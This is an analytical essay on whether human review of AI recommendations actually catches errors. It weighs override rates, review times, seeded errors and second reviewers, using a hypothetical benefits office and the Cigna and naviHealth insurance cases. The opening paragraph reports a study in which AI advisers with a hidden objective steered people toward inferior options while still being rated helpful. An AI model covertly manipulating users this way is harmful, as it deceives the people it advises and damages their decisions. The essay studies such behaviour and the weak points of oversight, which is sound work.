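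AI advisers can also lead people, or at least non-professionals, to clearly worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. They raised people's preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet most participants still called them helpful. But nobody had told the participants to review the advice, and they had no file to check it against.

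### Evidence that reviewers can correct a machine

The best-known evidence in favour of review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software shows them a risk score based on the county's records, but a technical fault sometimes made it display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with those the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

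These were real decisions by experienced staff, which makes the result more relevant to a benefits office than most experiments. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, so staff did not ignore the scores entirely. This matters because staff who never looked at the scores would also appear to resist the wrong ones.

It is more plausible that staff weighed the score against what they had heard from the caller and read in the records. A wrong score would conflict with that other evidence more often than a right one, so staff would go against it more often. They could have avoided acting on many errors this way without recognising any of them, and the child would benefit just the same. But a county could lose this protection without changing the rule that requires review, if it cut the time for reading records or persuaded staff to trust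 the score more.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. The fault was not randomly assigned, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Also, a "wrong" score is one that differed from what the software should have calculated, and even the correctly calculated score could have been a poor guide to the child's safety.

The other encouraging result comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, but the share of changes that the firm later undid did not rise. If overwhelmed reviewers had been approving bad code, one would expect that share to have risen.

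But the share of changes that are reverted could stay steady even if review got much worse. Suppose that 10% of proposed changes used to be faulty and reviewers caught 80% of those, so 2% of all proposals were faulty and got through. If AI lowered the faulty share to 4% but reviewers caught only half of those, 2% would still get through. Automated tests could also have stopped errors that people missed. Developers may repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The result is good evidence that doubling output did not cause an obvious collapse in quality, although twice as many changes at a constant share still means twice as many reverted ones. To credit the reviewers, one would need to know how many faults reached them.

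### Where reviewers do well and badly

Access to independent information seems to explain more of these results than anything else. The hotline staff had the caller's account as well as the score. Participants in the radiology experiment and the heart-sound trial had only the same X-ray or recording as the AI, and its advice sometimes made them less accurate. A person who has only the AI's evidence can disagree only by trusting her own reading of it over the machine's. *Human rights in the loop* (Digital Society & Policy, 2026) discusses a September report in which Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights asks for something similar to independent information. The committee wants a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form a view that the system's output has not simply shaped.

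Expertise helps reviewers less than one might hope. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work closely, so they finished less of the test. In the Anthropic study, however, neither experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The two findings are compatible, because knowing data science helps someone recognise an invalid solution but gives them no particular reason to reject a valid one.

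Skilled people can lose accuracy even where there is a right answer. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, cites an older experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. With the computer's help, the six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers. Six is a small group, but the result is a reason not to assume that a hospital can solve the problem by assigning its best people. Requarth also cites a study in which a manipulated asking price swayed estate agents as much as it swayed students, though the agents largely denied it. So an office can't rely on experienced staff to tell it when the AI has influenced them.

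The debate treats review time as important, but the evidence on it is weaker than that suggests. The ICO links superficial review to large numbers of applications, and the experts in Iqbal's study completed less when they scrutinised more. It's reasonable to guess that a caseworker with 12 minutes would catch more errors than one with two, but none of the studies in this section randomly assigned reviewers different amounts of time.

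The AI's errors are much more common in the experiments than in the benefits office. Four of 18 drafts were faulty in the test by Biro and colleagues, and three of six recommendations were faulty in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. In the benefits office the rate is one in 20, and better systems will lower it. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, as airport screeners do with weapons, reviewers in a busy clinic could catch less than a third of them. They could also catch more, because physicians in a simulation know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes and may be less careful than they would be in a clinic.

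Reviewers need authority too, but it does not have to be complete. The hotline staff corrected many wrong scores even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff at the Polish employment offices could formally change the result, but a warning that the ministry would check made overrides rare. The deciding factor may be whether a reviewer expects her supervisor to listen. Digital Society & Policy adds to the committee's conditions that reviewers must have enough time to use their authority. Some reviewers see an error and still let it pass, and more evidence or training would not fix that.

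### A trial that could settle it

Existing studies rarely combine real decisions with known errors under controlled conditions. A benefits office could do so by running a trial on ordinary applications and having senior caseworkers audit every file. The office would send decision letters only after the audit, so no applicant would lose a benefit because of the experiment.

Review time and the information available to reviewers seem most worth varying. Each caseworker would have three minutes per file in some weeks and 12 in others, in random order, so that differences between caseworkers would not distort the comparison. For a random half of the files, a colleague would telephone the applicant before the review and add the answers to the file, giving the reviewer information the AI never had. Because the two conditions vary independently, every file would contribute to both comparisons.

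If reviewers catch 35% of errors under one condition and 60% under the other, a trial with about 60 wrong recommendations under each condition has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, getting 120 errors requires 2,400 files, or about two and a half months of the office's work. At 15 minutes per file, the audit would take 600 hours, which is a lot, but much less than years of reviews that may not work. Detecting a difference smaller than 25 percentage points would require a larger trial, and so would testing whether the extra telephone information helps only when there is time to read it.

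The auditors should mark which errors a careful person could have found and measure the false override rate. Caseworkers should also handle a separate random set of files without AI recommendations, so that the office can tell whether caseworkers and the AI together do better than either alone.

If caseworkers caught most of the errors even in three minutes, the rule requiring review would be enough, and the critics would be wrong about this office. If they caught most errors only with more time or the extra information, the office would have a case for fewer and longer reviews. If they still missed most of the detectable errors with 12 minutes and the applicant's own answers, the office should stop counting their review as protection and either improve the AI or stop using it.

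## Do the metrics show real engagement?

Auditing every file in a trial takes hundreds of hours, so most organisations will judge their reviewers by numbers that are easier to collect, such as how often they override the AI and how long they spend on a file. Even if nobody tries to make these numbers look good, they can be accurate and still be weak evidence of whether anyone considered the case.

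### Override rates

The caseworkers in the benefits office override 40 of 1,000 recommendations, or 4%. Imagine a clerk who does the same job without reading anything and overrides 40 recommendations at random. One recommendation in 20 is wrong, so on average he corrects two errors and reverses 38 sound recommendations:

| | Careful team | Random clerk |
|---|---|---|
| **Override rate** | 4% | 4% |
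| **AI errors corrected** | 30 | 2 |
| **Sound recommendations reversed** | 10 | 38 |
| **Wrong decisions sent out** | 30 | 86 |

Without review, the office would send out 50 wrong decisions, so the clerk does considerable harm. But his override rate is the same as the careful team's. With a 4% override rate, the number of wrong decisions can be anywhere from 10, if every override corrects an error, to 90, if none does.

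Comparing the override rate with the AI's error rate can reveal needless overrides as well as missed errors. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, at least 30 of the 40 overrides must be mistakes, and the caseworkers probably distrust the AI too much. Having a senior colleague check the overrides would also distinguish the clerk from the careful team, because the colleague would uphold about two of his 40 overrides and 30 of theirs.

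A change in the rate is harder to interpret. Suppose it falls from 4% to 2%. The vendor may have improved the AI, or the caseworkers may have become more passive:

| | Before | Better AI | More passive caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI errors** | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| **AI errors corrected** | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| **Sound recommendations reversed** | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Override rate** | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| **Wrong decisions sent out** | 30 | 15 | 40 |

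Checking the overrides doesn't help here, because 15 of the 20 are right in both cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI output, states the problem generally. If an AI produces *V* outputs with an error probability of *p*, and reviewers detect a share *d* of the errors, they catch *V* × *p* × *d* errors and miss *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*). The organisation sees only the errors they catch, so it can't tell whether *p* or *d* has halved.

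To tell them apart, somebody has to check recommendations that caseworkers accepted. An audit of 300 randomly chosen acceptances would find about three missed errors if the AI had improved and about 11 if the caseworkers had become more passive. At 15 minutes per file, the audit would take 75 hours.

### Time and activity

A five-second review is good evidence of rubber-stamping, but longer times are ambiguous. An experienced caseworker who knows that tax records lag behind payslips might check two dates, see the conflict and decide in 90 seconds. The log would look the same if an inattentive clerk opened the same two documents, looked at his phone and clicked "confirm" after 90 seconds.

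Even long reviews can find much less than expected. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, November 2026) describes how a company reviews AI-generated video ads for online shops. Each ad lasts 15 seconds and has four or five scenes. AI models flag possible faults, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. People then accept or reject each flag and add faults that the models missed. Five reviewers assessed 120 ads this way. Two people, one of them from the first group, then reviewed 60 of the same ads without seeing the flags.

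The majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes with the flags on screen, while the two reviewers who worked without them marked 26% on average. The person who saw the ads both ways marked 57% with the flags and 19% without.

The reviewers without flags also worked faster, taking a median of 2.9 minutes per ad instead of 4.1. To see whether speed explained the gap, Agarwaal and colleagues looked at the reviews without flags that lasted at least 4.1 minutes. In these reviews, the reviewers marked the product as wrong in 35% of scenes, while the majority in the first round had marked 65% in the same ads.

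Nobody had established which of the marked faults were real, so some of those that reviewers without flags left unmarked may have been false alarms. In a separate test on scenes that people had labelled without seeing the AI's flags, only 26 of the AI's 56 product flags were right. Reviewers in the main round nevertheless accepted 75% of its product findings, so some may have followed the AI in marking faults that weren't there. Either explanation counts against review time as a measure of scrutiny, because people either overlooked many real faults in long reviews or approved many false alarms after taking just as long.

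Both people who worked without flags also got faster as they went on, but with different results:

| | Median time, first 20 ads | Median time, last 20 ads | Scenes marked, first 20 ads | Scenes marked, last 20 ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New to the ads** | 4.3 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 31% | 30% |
| **Had seen the ads before** | 4.4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 25% | 12% |

A manager who saw only the times might conclude that both had become careless or that both had become more practised. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, and it covers only two people, so it is more an illustration than a finding.

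The time a reviewer spends is some evidence of engagement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI agent, participants who detected a hidden defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause more without typing. A dashboard that counts keystrokes as engagement would record those pauses as inactivity. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, so asking reviewers how sure they are is no substitute for measuring time. Physiological measurements differed too much between people to be a good general indicator.

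Attention may also change from one task to the next. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a monthly average could hide a lot of variation.

The benefits office could make better use of its timings by comparing how long each caseworker spends on different files. When the documents in a file contradict each other, someone who reads them should usually take longer. If a caseworker spends 90 seconds on every file, her manager has a reason to look more closely. But even a caseworker who slows down for the difficult files may decide them wrongly.

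### Seeded errors

Seeded errors test engagement more directly, but they show only whether reviewers notice the kinds of error someone thought to plant, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. A caseworker who catches every outdated income figure might still overlook misread medical evidence.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones of a similar kind. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review code for computer hardware. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, such as a comparison sign, while an AI-written bug is part of code that was generated to look right.

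*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a similar gap in automated checks on a model's answers from a database. The checks withheld between 70% and 100% of answers with planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced itself. The figures for planted errors are somewhat inflated, because the checks also withheld a third or more of the same answers before the errors were added.

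Both studies tested software, so the gap may be a different size for people. But Mahmud's explanation could apply to caseworkers too. If someone changes an income figure by hand, the new figure may clash with the rest of the AI's explanation, whereas the AI's own mistake comes with an explanation that fits it. Ghanem's ratio of misses on the AI's own errors to misses on other errors would be about 3.1 for Mahmud's models. If the ratio were the same for caseworkers, an office that caught 80% of seeded errors would catch only about 38% of the AI's own errors.

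Some planted errors turn out not to matter. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers inserted errors into radiology reports, intending all of them to be clinically significant, but radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. A reviewer who lets such a finding pass may have used good judgement, though a simple catch rate would count it as a miss. Specialists should therefore check planted errors before an office uses them.

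A test that uses seeded errors can also leave out the errors that are hardest to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions made by deleting information from the paper. If a benefits office seeded only wrong figures, its test could not show whether caseworkers notice a missing document.

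### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss something they rarely encounter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers looking for a target among other objects in laboratory experiments could miss 40% or more of the targets when one appeared in no more than 10% of searches. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published one of these experiments in 2005.

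Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal clinical workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

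The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways too, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They think people who expect few targets stop searching sooner and are less willing to call an ambiguous sign a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

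This creates a problem for an office that uses seeded errors, and the problem grows as the AI improves. If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, adding 20 seeded errors raises the error rate from 5% to about 7%. If it makes only five, the same 20 seeded errors raise the rate from 0.5% to 2.5%, five times the usual level. Reviewers may then catch more errors during the test than they do in ordinary months.

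How often each kind of error occurs also matters. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A caseworker might similarly catch most outdated income figures but miss a mix-up between two applicants with the same name if she sees one only once a year.

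Seeding can help people find rare things, but mainly the kinds of things that were seeded. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for rare letters and mixed in known targets with feedback. This improved detection, but when there were two possible letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared among the known targets. Eye tracking showed that people looked more for the features of the frequently tested letter but did not inspect more items overall. A caseworker could likewise become very good at catching the seeded errors without reading the rest of the file more carefully.

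More detection can also come with more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which participants searched for targets in a simulated breast-screening task. When fake targets were added, participants found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled. They had become more willing to report a target, but no better at telling whether one was present.

A standard measure from psychology separates the ability to detect errors from the readiness to object. Applied to the benefits office, it is:

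**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)**

The function *z* converts each rate into its position on a bell curve. The random clerk catches 4% of errors and overrides 4% of sound recommendations, so his d′ is 0. The careful team's is about 2.6. In an example from Gan and Gan, reviewers who catch 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate have the same d′ as reviewers who catch 79% with a 20% false-alarm rate. The second group would still do serious harm in the benefits office, where they would wrongly reverse 190 of the 950 sound recommendations each month.

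Twenty seeds a month give only a rough catch rate for the whole team, and an even rougher one for each reviewer. If five caseworkers share the seeds equally, each gets four, and a caseworker who catches two could have a true catch rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. In the mammogram study, each of the 14 radiologists saw about eight test cases in nine months, fewer than four of which showed cancer.

### Noticing an error without changing anything

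A reviewer can doubt the AI without showing it in her final decision. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored each video alone. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them that some of its scores were planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score.

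| | Planted errors | Correct AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Average agreement with the AI** | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| **Expert clearly disagreed (rating of 1 or 2)** | 44% | 10% |
| **Expert revised own score** | 21% | 17% |

The experts' agreement ratings show that they often doubted the planted scores, but their revisions barely reflect this. A manager who counted edits would conclude that the experts reacted in much the same way to right and wrong advice.

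They could act on their doubts without changing anything, because they had already given their own scores, and keeping a good score was the right response to a bad suggestion. But a caseworker in the benefits office who doubts a wrong refusal and still clicks "confirm" lets the error through. A log would record both as having made no change.

The office could therefore ask caseworkers to rate how much they agree with each recommendation, separately from recording their decision. If a caseworker confirms a refusal but gives it a rating of only 2, a colleague could check the file before the letter goes out. Managers could also use the ratings to see whether caseworkers are missing errors or noticing them and letting them pass, perhaps because they lack time or fear a complaint.

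Ratings don't solve the problem of choosing which errors to plant, though. The experts clearly disagreed with 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. An organisation could almost double its measured catch rate by planting larger errors, even if its reviewers were no more careful.

### When two reviewers approve the same answer

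Some organisations require a second approval for important decisions. How much it adds depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 40% of the AI's errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 16%, and eight of the benefits office's 50 errors get past them. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20 get past them, and the second review has caught nothing. In general, if *m* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses:

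**Share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28%, or 14 errors.

Seeing the same AI answer can make two people's judgements more alike. In the product-video study, reviewers who saw the AI's flags agreed fairly well about which products were wrong, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The two people who worked without flags scored 0.17. These scores are not strictly comparable, because they come from slightly different formulas and partly different reviewers.

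A more detailed comparison from the same study gives a similar result. It looks at scenes that several reviewers saw and in which at least one marked the product as wrong. The AI had usually flagged these scenes. More than one reviewer marked the fault in 88% of the scenes the AI had flagged, but in only 10% of those it hadn't. Reviewers may have agreed because the AI pointed out real faults that anyone would recognise once they saw them, or because they all followed the same false alarms. The agreement score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

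Asking the same source again helps little. When Mahmud took the majority of five answers from the same AI model, accuracy did not improve, because at least 93% of items received five identical verdicts. Different systems can catch errors that others miss. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, while all the systems together found 93. However, Litvak did not measure false alarms, and combining the systems' findings would also combine their false alarms.

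The second caseworker should decide before seeing either the AI's answer or her colleague's, so that two approvals count as two judgements. Even then, both caseworkers might rely on the same outdated tax record. Gan and Gan give a similar warning about a human reviewer and an AI model that share incorrect reference material. A second reviewer adds more by telephoning the applicant than by rereading the file.

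### Which measures rule out which failures

No single metric in the benefits office would distinguish a careful reviewer from every kind of poor one. But some combinations can make particular failures unlikely:

| Possible failure | Measures that would reveal it | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworkers approve files without opening them** | Document log and very short review times | Documents opened but not read |
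| **They override at random** | Audit of overrides | Errors among the recommendations they accept |
| **They accept most of the AI's errors** | Random audit of acceptances, together with the audit of overrides | Errors that the file doesn't reveal |
| **They abandon right answers for the AI's** | Provisional answers, final decisions and audited answers | Cases where they agreed with the AI from the start |
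| **They notice errors but let them pass** | Agreement ratings and audited decisions | Doubts they don't report |
| **They can't find the errors even when they try** | Files without an AI recommendation, with audited answers | Kinds of error missing from the test |
| **Two reviewers repeat the AI's mistake** | Second decision made without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's | Mistakes in documents that both use |

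Most rows of the table require audited answers, which cost much more than logs.

Testing people without the AI matters more over time, because even an engaged reviewer may gradually lose the skill to judge its advice. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who began using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of procedures done without the AI, down from 28.4% before. A hospital that measured only assisted procedures could not have detected this fall. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain it.

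Researchers have not tested whether any of these metrics predicts how many natural AI errors a reviewer catches. They have done something close to this in airports, where they compared screeners' scores on fictional threats with their results in covert tests.

A group of benefits offices could run this kind of test using the AI's own past mistakes. They would first audit random files until they found 30 errors, without knowing which ones caseworkers had caught. Using only errors that someone had already corrected would make the test too easy. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, finding 30 errors would mean auditing about 600 files, which takes 150 hours at 15 minutes each.

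Over six months, each caseworker would receive copies of the 30 files among her ordinary work, about five a month among 200 files. Some caseworkers would see a given file with the AI's wrong recommendation and others would see it with no recommendation, so that the researchers could distinguish deference to the AI from a lack of knowledge. An audit of ordinary files would measure the false override rate. The offices would also record review times, documents opened, override rates, provisional answers and catch rates on artificial seeds.

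The study would need about 85 caseworkers to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between a metric and the catch rate. It would need more in practice, because 30 errors give only a rough estimate of each person's catch rate. The researchers should repeat the test a year later to see whether a metric that worked at first still works. Managers should not see individual scores during the study, because it is meant to test the metrics when nobody has a reason to improve their scores.

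## What happens when people are judged by the metrics?

A caseworker who knows that her manager will see her numbers has a reason to improve them, and she may find it easiest to do so without reading the file. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem that statistical patterns tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later paraphrase: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated what is known as Campbell's law, that the more weight an indicator has in decisions, the more it tends to distort the activity it measures.

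The two laws describe different kinds of damage. If the benefits office requires at least five minutes per file, a caseworker can open a file, do something else for five minutes and then click "confirm". Her manager can no longer use review time to judge whether she checked the file, but claimants are no worse off than if she had confirmed at once. If the office instead requires her to override a tenth of all recommendations, she may reverse sound ones to reach the quota, so the metric itself harms claimants.

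You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model how people divide their effort under such pressure. Their subject is scientists who write papers, but the mathematics fits caseworkers too. A person puts a share *e* of her effort into good work and the rest into looking good. With probability *q* somebody checks the work properly, and otherwise appearances count. If *f*(*e*) is what good work earns and *γ* is the return on appearances, she maximises:

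**f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e)**

Suppose *f*(*e*) is 2*e* − *e*² and *γ* is 1.5. If nobody checks, the caseworker puts 25% of her effort into good work. That share rises to 62.5% if the office checks half of her files, and to 92.5% if it checks 90% of them. Suppose a chatbot can then write convincing reasons for her decisions, which raises *γ* to 2. Without checks, she now puts no effort into good work. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out caseworkers who simply care about claimants. But it suggests that an office can't fix a metric just by defining it more cleverly, and also has to check some of the work being measured.

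### Review times at Cigna

In the best-documented cases, managers pressed reviewers to be fast rather than thorough. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that checks each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. Company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

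Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care.

Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, but the scorecards probably don't explain why doctors spent an average of only 1.2 seconds on each case. According to Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, the system saved money because no doctor had to open a file.

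The effect of a speed metric is easier to see among Cigna doctors who did open files. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe a monthly dashboard that Cigna shared with more than 70 of them. It listed a "handle time" for each type of case, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the doctors' scores, but the reporters found a formula that exactly reproduced 87% of them:

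**Score = (cases handled × handle time) / hours worked**

By this formula, a doctor who spends all her time on cases expected to take four minutes, but averages six minutes on each, scores 67%. In 2020 Cigna told one doctor, Debby Day, to reach at least 70% or risk dismissal. Day said she kept finding mistakes in the files that nurses had prepared. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's, and another had recommended refusing a neck scan when the injury was to the hip. Correcting such mistakes took time and did not raise her score. She said some colleagues pasted in the nurse's wording for a denial and moved on, which people at Cigna called "click and close".

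Cigna replied that it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and had never heard of "click and close". It called Day a disgruntled former employee, denied that doctors' pay depended on handle times, and said that denials take longer than approvals. But in 2019 Day's manager had told her in writing that case volume was one factor in raises and bonuses. The evidence is limited because the recommendations came from nurses rather than an AI, and nobody compared the error rates of fast and slow doctors.

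Pressure for speed may also do lasting harm. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which people who received direct answers from a system came to rely on it more over time, and then missed even obvious errors. If an office rewards quick confirmations, its caseworkers might therefore stay careless even after the rewards stop.

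Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue but dismissed six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The *Joint Stipulation* (August 2026) names two remaining plaintiffs and proposes giving the parties until March 2027 to argue whether the case can be a class action. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. Neither case has reached a trial on whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful.

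### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, set targets for how closely the nursing home stays of its case managers' patients matched an algorithm's predictions. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. Case managers run it, gather the medical records and either press for more care or recommend that payment stop. A company doctor makes the final decision. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents with the case managers' performance goals. The days their patients stayed had to be within 3% of the algorithm's prediction in 2022 and within 1% in 2023.

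The target applied to each case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total 101 days. One case manager had 27 patients on the list. If the algorithm had predicted 17 days for each, as it did for one of them, the target would have allowed fewer than five extra days across all 27. The 2023 figure also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient who relapsed early could make the target easier to meet.

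Former case managers said that missing the target put their jobs at risk. NaviHealth fired one of them, Amber Lynch, who said the reasons included her length-of-stay figures and late paperwork. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. It said that doctors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. It also said that the target was one of several measures, was based on company-wide data and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

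Even if all of that is true, disagreement with the algorithm counted as a sign of poor work under the target. A case manager who correctly noticed that a prediction was too short would look worse than one who hadn't noticed.

The benefits office could do similar damage by setting either a maximum or a minimum override rate. The table assumes that caseworkers who have to override more recommendations choose the extra ones at random:

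| | Overrides | AI errors corrected | Sound recommendations reversed | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No target** | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| **At most 1%** | 10 | 10 at best | 0 at best | 40 at best |
| **At least 10%** | 100 | about 31 | about 69 | about 88 |

The quota leaves claimants much worse off than they would be with no review at all, when 50 wrong decisions would go out. Caseworkers might find a harmless way to meet the quota, such as changing a comma in the letter if the software counts any edit as an override. Claimants would then be safe, but the override rate would be meaningless.

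Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and a federal judge in Minnesota allowed claims for breach of contract to go ahead in February 2025 (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). The plaintiffs rely on plan documents which stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). Customers can therefore try to enforce a promise of human judgement. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose records on whether it had designed its AI tool to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). UnitedHealth denies liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, and notes that the court has dismissed most of the original claims and has not certified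 a class.

### What doctors write when software demands a reason

Hospital doctors have long had to give reasons for overriding computer warnings. Their prescribing software warns them about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, and they often have to enter a reason to override a warning. These warnings mostly follow fixed rules, so they are simpler than AI advice, but doctors enter their reasons in the same kind of box on the screen.

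*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million warnings at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. The software required doctors to choose a reason from a menu, and 37.7% of the time they chose "no overridden reason selected". Another 43.3% of the time they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why they overrode the warning. Doctors typed their own text in 13,461 cases, and 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

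The doctors had good reasons to ignore most of the warnings but no time to write them down. Pharmacists examined 307 of the overridden warnings and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate. Inpatients' prescriptions set off more than three warnings per drug, and a doctor could trigger duplicate warnings just by combining tablets of different strengths to make up one dose.

Grading clinicians on how good their reasons for overrides look may reward the wrong people, because a plausible reason can be worth less than a blank. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often at a group of American practices. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended". Among the 121 acceptable overrides with that reason, patient records showed that the clinician had done the monitoring in only 35.5%. In 80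 other cases the clinician chose "other" and wrote nothing, and the researchers found a possible justification in the notes for 70.

People in these studies had to fill in a compulsory field, but no score affected their pay, so the results show only what people do to get past a screen. If a score did affect her pay, a caseworker would probably word her entries more carefully, but she might not review the file any more carefully. You et al. cite a trial at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which an AI assistant checked whether authors had completed a checklist properly. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could pass its checks with invented justifications.

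### Hunting for seeded errors

Catching seeded errors is harder to fake than giving reasons, because the office knows the right answer. But a caseworker can learn to recognise the seeds, perhaps because they are copies of closed files with old reference numbers or always arrive on a Monday. Suppose she normally catches 60% of errors and learns to spot a third of the seeds this way. If she still catches 60% of the other seeds, her score rises to 73%. If looking for the signs distracts her, so that she catches only 50% of the errors she has to find by reading, her score still rises to 67%, and her manager sees an improvement even though she misses more real errors.

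### How organisations stay outside a rule

Organisations can also avoid the stricter rules for automated decisions without improving their decisions, by describing a tool as decision support or having somebody sign what the software has decided. PxDx may be an example of the second approach. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and each PxDx denial carried a doctor's name. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that colleagues had thought the idea "might fall into a legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it.

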